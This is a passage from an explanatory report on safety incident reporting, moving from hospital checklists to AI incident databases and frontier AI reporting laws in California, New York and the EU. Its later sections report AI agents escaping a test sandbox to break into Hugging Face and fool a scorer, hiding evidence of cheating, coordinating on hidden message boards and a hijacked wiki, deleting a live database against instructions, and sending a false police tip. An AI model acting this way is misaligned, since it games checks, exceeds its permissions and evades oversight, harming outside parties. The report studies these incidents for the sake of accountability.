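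Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a founder of patient safety research, argued in an accompanying editorial that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams had not really used it. Hospitals themselves had reported nearly complete use, but staff can tick a box without checking the antibiotics. Researchers' observations in the English intensive care units make his explanation believable. Even in the original eight hospitals, the share of patients who received all six safety steps that researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

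Even if Leape is right about the checklist, that may not help a health ministry much. A ministry can require hospitals to adopt a checklist, but it cannot make surgeons take it seriously. The Ontario study measured what happened after near-universal adoption, which is what a government deciding on a similar rule needs to know. Leape's explanation would also be easier to test if someone had watched a sample of operations. Without those observations, supporters can blame any failure on poor use, and sceptics can blame it on the checklist itself.

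### Whether to wait for evidence

Leape had already debated how much evidence a safety practice needs before hospitals spread it. In 2001 Shojania and colleagues reviewed 79 safety practices for AHRQ and rated them largely by the strength of the research behind them. Sterile barriers for central lines were among the 11 rated highest. Many organisational measures were rated lower, often because nobody had tested them well.

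Leape, Berwick and Bates objected in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, in 2002. They pointed out that aviation had become safer through many sensible changes that nobody had tested in randomised trials. Some safety practices are hard to test that way, and patients are harmed while hospitals wait, so they argued that it was better to act on reasonable judgement and accept a few mistakes. Shojania and colleagues replied in the same issue that sensible-looking practices can fail or cause new kinds of harm, and that they use money and attention that could have gone to something proven.

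The checklist is the kind of cheap, plausible, aviation-inspired practice that Leape and his colleagues had in mind. Its rapid spread does not seem to have hurt patients in Ontario, but any benefit was much smaller than the first study reported. This somewhat supports Shojania's side, especially if hospitals came to believe they had dealt with surgical safety.

One of the review's own top-rated practices, giving certain patients beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) around the time of surgery, did worse. In 2008 the POISE trial of more than 8,000 patients found that a beta-blocker prevented some heart attacks but raised deaths from 2.3% to 3.1% and doubled the rate of strokes. The earlier trials had been too small to justify the top rating. This reflects badly on the ratings, but it strengthens the case for testing a practice on a large scale before everyone adopts it.

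The central-line projects complicate the argument because there was already good evidence for the practices themselves. Nobody had tested how best to get busy staff to follow them. There was no need to wait for more trials of handwashing, but England spent two years on a national programme without finding out how much the programme added.

A staggered start is a reasonable compromise, because every hospital gets the practice within a year or two and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. It works best if the order is random and the waiting hospitals cannot easily start early. England's organisers did not randomise the order, and Michigan's said they could not, because every unit wanted to choose its own starting date. Keeping hospitals from starting early is even harder when the practice is as simple as using a better skin antiseptic, and few people would want to stop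 them.

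## Public AI incident databases built from news reports

The Michigan and English projects could count infections because hospitals test patients' blood. Nobody keeps a comparable count of AI failures. Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in late 2018, modeling it on incident reporting in aviation and nuclear power (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). Pilots and plant operators report their own problems, but few AI companies were required to or wanted to. The database used news articles instead, as do the other main public collections.

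### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. If editors decide that it describes an incident, they add it to an existing entry or open a new one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* and found 962 incidents, backed by 4,743 reports. Most contributors had submitted a single report, but a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most prolific were current or former editors.

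The OECD's monitor uses software to select and classify events in the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event is listed under the most common classification. Another model writes a summary and labels from three of the articles, then compares the event with the ten most similar entries to determine whether to merge it with any of them. Between 10 and 30 events a day remain after this process (the OECD gives both figures). The OECD does not independently verify the news it lists.

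AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has human curators and accepts submissions from the public. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label each by cause, type of risk and severity. Mylius (2025) developed the labelling tool and presented it as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*.

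| Repository | Who finds and admits cases | Near misses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public and editors submit, editors decide | Count as incidents | 1,618 incident numbers, July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News service and language models | Separate, as hazards | Over 17,000, including hazards, September 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public and curators | Count as incidents | Hundreds, early 2025 |
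| MIT tracker | Takes them from the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database | About 1,600, 2026 |

### When nothing bad has happened yet

In one near miss recorded in the AI Incident Database, Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who edit the database, write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that they file more general dangers separately as "issues" and plan to align these with the OECD's hazards.

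AIAAIC's definition also includes potential harm, but it covers only "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug and a nurse notices in time. The AI Incident Database could list this as an incident and the OECD as a hazard, while AIAAIC would count it as an incident only once the public found out. In practice, all three would miss it if the nurse told nobody, because no journalist would write about it.

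Journalists write about warnings, so the hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* are quite unlike the near misses that pilots report. Of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September 2026, eight were hazards. Seven concerned warnings, proposals or pledges, such as a speech by China's minister of state security. The eighth covered the launch of a Meta product that worried privacy experts. None described a system that had nearly hurt someone. Two of the eight seem to be duplicates that the software failed to merge, both covering a call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development.

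Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents mostly define incidents more narrowly than these repositories do, and often leave out near misses too.

### Fifteen incidents in Kosovo

The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it used to. The editor Daniel Atherton publishes a summary of new entries every three months. The following totals come from the incident numbers in Atherton (2025), Atherton (February 2026) and Atherton (August 2026), all titled *AI Incident Roundup*.

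| Period | New incident numbers |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

The number of entries rose by more than a third in the last period, to 148. Fifteen of these are about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and they account for more than a third of the increase. They also include 14 of the period's 25 entries on political influence. Atherton had seen reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local press and worked backwards through older stories. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

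The search was worthwhile because it preserved cases that foreign media had mostly ignored. It also suggests how many incidents a similar search might find elsewhere. Richards and colleagues describe the database's sources as almost exclusively English-language, so a harm reported only in another language usually enters the database only if an editor like Atherton looks for it.

Other entries are added late. More than a third of the incidents added from May to July 2026 had happened in 2025 or earlier. One was the arrest of a woman in Maryland in June 2021, allegedly after a false facial-recognition match. Part of the delay is the time between the incident and the first news report, which the database charts for every incident (AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*). The rest is the time between that report and an editor adding the case. Totals for recent months are therefore always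 incomplete.

How much time editors have also affects the trend in recorded incidents. Fewer reports entered the database in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection, not a real fall in incidents. Growth is often measured from that year. TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that malicious uses have risen eightfold since 2022. The rise is probably real, since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and deepfake tools improved quickly, but both figures exaggerate it unless editors have since added the missing cases.

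Even extensive news coverage of an incident may not identify the technology involved, and nobody can send lessons to an unidentified developer. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton told Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the press names Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that made the fake video. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the organisation using the system was known in 9.4% of the incidents they examined, and that 80% of those cases involved deepfakes.

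The databases contain almost no failures that developers caught before release. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only 2% of entries concern systems not yet deployed, although developers test their models heavily at that stage and presumably find many faults. Two exceptions from 2026 affected the world outside the laboratory, which made them much harder to keep private. In April, an Anthropic model under evaluation posted details of an exploit on public websites, and in July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

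### Reading the shares by type of risk

The MIT tracker sorts incidents into seven types of risk. When it covered roughly 1,200 incidents, malicious actors accounted for 35% of them and failures or limitations of AI systems for 22%, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. Among incidents from 2025, the malicious share was 57%.

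A scam has many of the features that made falls so prominent in hospital reports. It has a victim, a date, usually a sum of money, and a story that a local newspaper can tell. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, social, economic and environmental harms never accounted for more than three reports in a year. A worker who doesn't get an interview because of a hiring algorithm may never learn that an algorithm was used. Cyberattacks are also rare in the tracker, perhaps because companies dislike publicising them and attackers don't reveal their tools.

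The share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but this cannot show that AI systems are becoming more reliable. If the press reported 100 such failures every year while reported scams rose from 50 to 200, the failures' share would fall from 67% to 33%. Incidents have also fallen as a share of all AI news, according to the OECD monitor's website, but that could happen because newspapers published more about AI companies' stock prices.

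Large changes in the kind of harm are more informative. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. This probably reflects more than a change in journalists' interests, because convincing deepfakes also became much cheaper to make. But the shares can't show how much of the change is real. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, appropriately describes its findings as changes in media coverage.

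The labels are uncertain too. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. The best language model did at least as well as the humans on every set of labels, but only after the team had refined the model's instructions using those same ten incidents, so it may do worse on others.

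The labelling also appears to have changed over time. The tracker classed 35% of incidents as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act in the earlier edition, but only 26% in a later one. Even if the later edition covered all 1,600 incidents, it would contain no more high-risk incidents than the earlier one. Either almost none of the new entries were high-risk or, more probably, the model had begun to classify incidents differently.

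### One puppy, one earthquake

Incident counts would be hard to interpret even if the press covered everything and the labels were perfect, because incidents have no standard size. For example, two entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 each count as one incident. One is about scammers who used a fake image of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for vet's fees. The other is about Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

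Paeth and colleagues describe several problems that editors cannot fully solve, including how to decide what counts as one incident. In the Netherlands, officials using a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, and some families lost their children to foster care. The database treats this as one incident, although it could have listed each family separately. It is also unclear when the harm began or ended. By contrast, Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents that were Tesla crashes. For repeated failures of the same system, the editors have proposed listing "variants" under one incident, which seems sensible for chatbots that make the same mistake with thousands of users.

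Some harms are visible only across many people. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, but it is hard to identify which viewers were harmed. The database lists such cases despite the acknowledged difficulty of comparing them with a car crash.

The editors' last problem is missing information. Sometimes only the company has the facts, and sometimes nobody does, because the system kept no logs or because it is impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without AI. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, and they recommend recording the uncertainty. One of the database's classification schemes does this by marking each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and quoting the supporting text, but by 2024 annotators had applied the scheme to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

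### Five official responses

In 2023 the database's editors began marking reports in which a developer or user of an AI system publicly responded to an incident. They hoped that companies would explain what had gone wrong. By March 2025 they had marked 163 reports, covering 48 of the 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues read these reports and found that only five were official responses a company had volunteered.

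Microsoft published a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The maker of a security robot that had knocked into a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre also made a statement. The companies said they intended to learn, but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently. None of the 163 entries seemed to have come to the database directly from a company.

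Most of the other reports quoted company spokespeople, who often blamed someone else, or covered reactions from victims, parents and politicians. The strongest reactions came when no developer or user was known. These incidents made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Companies that had both built and run the system were responsible for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with responses. In one case with no known developer or user, fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school. Parents organised, police investigated and state legislators promised a new law.

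Five responses is a minimum, because companies may have fixed problems without announcing it and editors may have missed some announcements. But nothing suggests that the database prompted the five responses or the New Jersey campaign. The companies and parents were reacting to the events and the press coverage, which the database recorded afterwards.

McGregor credits the database with more indirect effects. The OECD drew on its work when designing a common form for reporting AI incidents, which led to work on international standards. Researchers have used its entries to classify software faults, and a study of an undergraduate course found that the entries gave students a greater sense of urgency about AI harms. In November 2025, visitors to the site downloaded enough data for nearly 80,000 copies of the whole database, although its operators suspect that some visitors were AI agents.

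McGregor also says the project has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, but does not name a product that changed because of an entry. The Innovations Exchange had the same weakness when it offered visitor satisfaction as evidence of success. Nobody has checked whether any developer avoided repeating an incident after reading about it, though this may well have happened.

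An entry is more likely to be useful if someone has investigated the event. Carl Macrae, the critic of hospital incident reporting, studied the first fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian and identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. He could do this because government investigators had published their findings, but for most AI incidents the only source is news coverage.

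### The founder's advice

McGregor expected companies and governments to build their own collections and share them. Eight years later, this largely hasn't happened, and McGregor thinks the main reason is liability. A company that writes a frank account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to that person's lawyers. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead record some of the same information in complaints and bug reports, without calling it harm.

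So McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This is realistic and would probably prevent some repeated failures, but companies would not be sharing what they learn with each other, at least for now. In 1974, United Airlines similarly warned its own pilots about a mountain, and a TWA crew hit it six weeks later.

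McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, and clearly label the collection as security incidents. Governments already coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and companies object less to these reports than to records of harm. The risk is that this temporary starting point becomes permanent and leaves out failures that don't involve an attack.

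### A registry that asks how the agent failed

A newer collection, described in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much that would leave out. It covers AI agents, which act through tools such as e-mail, web browsers or a company's databases, and physical systems such as robots. In one entry, a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

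The team searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records as well as the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. They required each record to have a source they could retrieve and a quotation from it, and set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. One person assigned the initial labels and a second checked all of them, but the second could see the first's choices, so the check was not independent. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

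| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but that figure depends mostly on how many researchers publish flaws. In the part of the registry about generative AI that acted on its own, one security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Removing those 75 raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

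Nearly half of the harmful events, 87 of 184, had no attacker. A government that collected only security incidents would probably miss most of these. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker planting instructions. None could have caught an agent that deletes a database unprompted. One well-documented case is enough to justify writing such a test, even if the registry is unrepresentative.

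The registry has required fields on how the agent failed, including how much freedom it had, what triggered the failure and which safeguards were in place. The team marks a field as unknown if the sources lack the information. Public sources usually report what happened and whether anyone was harmed. But how the safeguards performed is unknown in 390 of the 487 records (80%), and the agent's access to tools is unknown in all of them.

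An engineer trying to prevent another deleted database would want to know whether the agent had permission to delete the data or found a way around a restriction. They would also want to know whether there was a confirmation step and, if so, whether it failed. Requiring fields for these facts improves on a news summary that leaves them out, because a blank field shows what is missing. Filling in the fields would require the agent's logs and settings, which usually only the developer or its customer has.

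## What AI developers report about their own models

Developers have many of the facts that public databases lack, and a few governments now require the largest developers to report some of what their models do. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has imposed a similar duty since August 2025. The first big test came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. California concluded that its law did not require a report.

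### What counts as reportable

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident". The definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, cover four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
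2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the level at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

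Only the fourth kind can be a near miss. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Legislators narrowed the bill to incidents that actually cause harm before passing it, and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee.

New York started with a wider definition. The first version of its RAISE Act would have required a developer to report the theft or escape of a model if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. An amending bill, published on the New York State Senate's website, repealed that version and adopted California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to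 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

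A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds deadlines. Signatories promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Unlike the Act, the code also mentions near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must use near misses to identify risks and reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest those risks are no longer acceptable. Signatories therefore have to track their near misses, but they don't have to report them to anyone.

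| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
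| What the public gets | Yearly anonymous totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymous totals from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Both states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

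New York's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's. Because both deadlines apply to the same events, New York's will bring reports in sooner but won't increase their number.

### A short form and a closed file

The reporting section of California's law, also on Counsel Stack, lists four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not list a cause or a remedy. Hospital incident forms also left these out, but a hospital could at least check the patient's records.

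The developer also decides whether an incident qualifies, and files nothing if it decides that one does not. Members of the public can submit reports through the same confidential portal. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

About every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. These summaries are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them.

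These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous totals, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The totals could be close to useless because the reporting law covers so few companies. If it covered five developers and one reported an incident, it would be hard to describe the incident without identifying the developer.

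Developers' incident reports are kept from the public and competitors, but they may still reach prosecutors. California's law lets the attorney general share the reports with other parts of government and sue developers who break the law. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the text of that state's rules, requires the office that receives reports to consider sending them to the attorney general. American aviation moved pilots' reports from the FAA to NASA to avoid this problem, but AI developers have neither a neutral recipient nor a waiver of penalties.

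### The victim reported first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. Its staff had detected and stopped the intrusion themselves. Days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they left it and attacked Hugging Face, apparently in search of the test answers.

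It is unclear whether OpenAI would have discovered or disclosed the break-in without Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI disclosed it, Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack, and anyone might have worked out who was responsible.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson added that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

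The officials were clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident. No public account mentions an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to judge. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it as KQED says. Outside investigators later found that the agents had tried to hide evidence of cheating, but that they were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Even if the agents had been trying to deceive people, the state would have needed to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The officials' answer is defensible, but they gave it before the investigators had published their findings.

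State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Newsom's office replied that lawmakers designed SB 53 so they could update it as threats evolve, and that OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen the law.

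### What Brussels heard

OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. A news report of uncertain origin, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official saying on 31 July that both companies had informed it of incidents "bilaterally before they become public". Hugging Face had already published, so in OpenAI's case this can only mean before the company's own announcement. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has made the contents of the notification public.

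OpenAI may not have owed the EU a report either. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that only the "serious harm to property" part of the definition might apply, but "property" there seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. California's law also counts intangible property such as data, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion.

LawAI adds that the Commission has recognised that the definition fits frontier models poorly and has tried to bring in cybersecurity through its guidelines. The code's five-day deadline for serious breaches also brings in cybersecurity, but only for signatories. The EU's duties, however, begin only when a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal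 one it had never released. A developer could therefore argue that the EU's rules don't cover its newest and least tested models.

The filing in The Next Web's title is about a separate episode. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to leave messages for one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and Reuters reported it in early September and found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report about the wiki.

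Hennis doubts that the Act required this report, because nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the harm to a little-used wiki does not amount to serious property damage. Hennis suggests that OpenAI filed because a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the code, and because the company had just promised more disclosure. Staying silent about something already in the news would also have been awkward. The Commission has not said when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it "without undue delay" or only once Reuters was asking questions.

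### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest public account of the Hugging Face break-in comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at the company, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

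The investigators also corrected the first explanation of the attack. The agents had found a general way to cheat on the test within hours, so they did not mainly need its answers. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked, so that their cheating would get past it. Only guarding the answers more closely would have left that motive in place, and a three-line statement on a state form would probably not have revealed it.

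Under OpenAI's conditions, the agreement excluded much of what an accident investigator would examine: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security failure extended, and how well OpenAI investigated and fixed the problems. In Washington, by contrast, the NTSB could examine what the FAA had known about the helicopter route and blame it for not acting.

Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong raised further doubts, partly by quoting the full report. The investigators could not run the unreleased model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's models, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the records. METR called one model's account of an agent's deceptive behaviour "substantially misleading".

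OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided computing for the work that METR valued at about $400,000, and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

The agreement also left out most of what happened before July. In a later presentation, OpenAI said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity then, two months before the break-in. This near miss would have been especially useful to share, but nobody outside the company seems to have heard about it at the time. Other AI developers therefore had no chance to act on it, though they might have ignored a warning. Babcock & Wilcox likewise knew about the stuck valve at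 Davis-Besse 18 months before Three Mile Island.

### Trust, with little to verify

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a study, led by Scott Singer, of California's law. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their models, and government bodies verify what they say. The disclosures should also help lawmakers write later rules. Lawmakers need that evidence because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could be dangerous.

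This is a sensible bargain if the state can check the reports. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to become better at evaluating models. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. Few people know the subject, so the same small group may end up working for both the developers and the state.

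There is little evidence of compliance so far. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law's incident rules are harder to enforce than its publication rules, because outsiders can notice a missing public document but not a missing confidential report.

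### Someone else could always tell

Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the break-in, other developers searched their own records and found similar incidents they had missed or not disclosed. Anthropic and Meta both published cases. The many disclosures in the second half of 2026 therefore partly reflect people looking harder, as the AI Incident Database's 15 entries on Kosovo did.

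Anthropic published more cases in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

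Two small organisations, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI agents, and Epoch AI, a research group, also published accounts of an incident on 13 November. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both. In October, Trajectory gave some of its agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch's website, where they tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they returned to the real one twice. Trajectory's account was unusually frank and described a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave.

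| Event in 2026 | Outside party | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a German wiki, spring | The wiki's owner | Outside researchers found it and Reuters reported it |
| Visa applications, May and August | US State Department | Anthropic told the government and published an account |
| Break-in, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it, then OpenAI identified its agents |
| False tip, July | Philadelphia police | Anthropic told the police and published an account |
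| Attempted break-in, October | Epoch AI | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs published on the same day |

In all five cases the agents reached somebody outside the organisation running them, who could have made the incident public. Neely thinks this explains why the November accounts were so candid, because each organisation could be sure the other would publish. The motive is Neely's inference, and both organisations also had reputations to build. But the explanation fits the other cases. The May message boards, which had stayed inside OpenAI, became public only after the attack on Hugging Face.

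Five published incidents can't settle the question, because the list leaves out any incident that a company kept quiet. Companies also have good reason to disclose an event with an outside victim, since the victim makes it more serious. A count of incidents that nobody outside the company could have seen would be a better test. The closest thing to one is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The companies had announced far fewer by July, when KQED could find public disclosures of containment failures from only two of them.

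None of the five clearly met a legal threshold. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered neither the wiki nor the incidents that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by early September. Even if it had covered the false police tip, Anthropic would have met the deadline, because California starts counting when the developer discovers an incident, which would have excluded the two months in which nobody noticed. A strict deadline may slightly favor developers that monitor their models less.

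OpenAI attributed the uneven record to the lack of an established industry standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to a PYMNTS article citing Reuters. It was true that no standard existed, but a company can notify the people affected without one.

### Washington asks to be told

The federal government became involved in October. After Anthropic's latest disclosures, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. In voluntary guidance published the next day, three federal agencies asked for reports of near misses, which the state laws do not require.

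In early November, Hoefer described the process as still being designed. Much depends on choices the task force had not announced, such as whether other developers will see the lessons and whether prosecutors will see the reports. It is also unclear how binding the word "must" is, because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. A bill in Congress would create federal reporting duties and override those of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

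A Pentagon official may get quick answers from companies that want government contracts and fear restrictions. But a national security office has reasons to keep what it learns secret, so the public might hear less than it does now.

### The case for reporting less

Supporters of narrow requirements worry that broader ones would bring costs, lawsuits and unhelpful information. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that sweeping requirements would burden companies and might "not produce information that's all that useful". Thierer preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and responding to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical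 ones.

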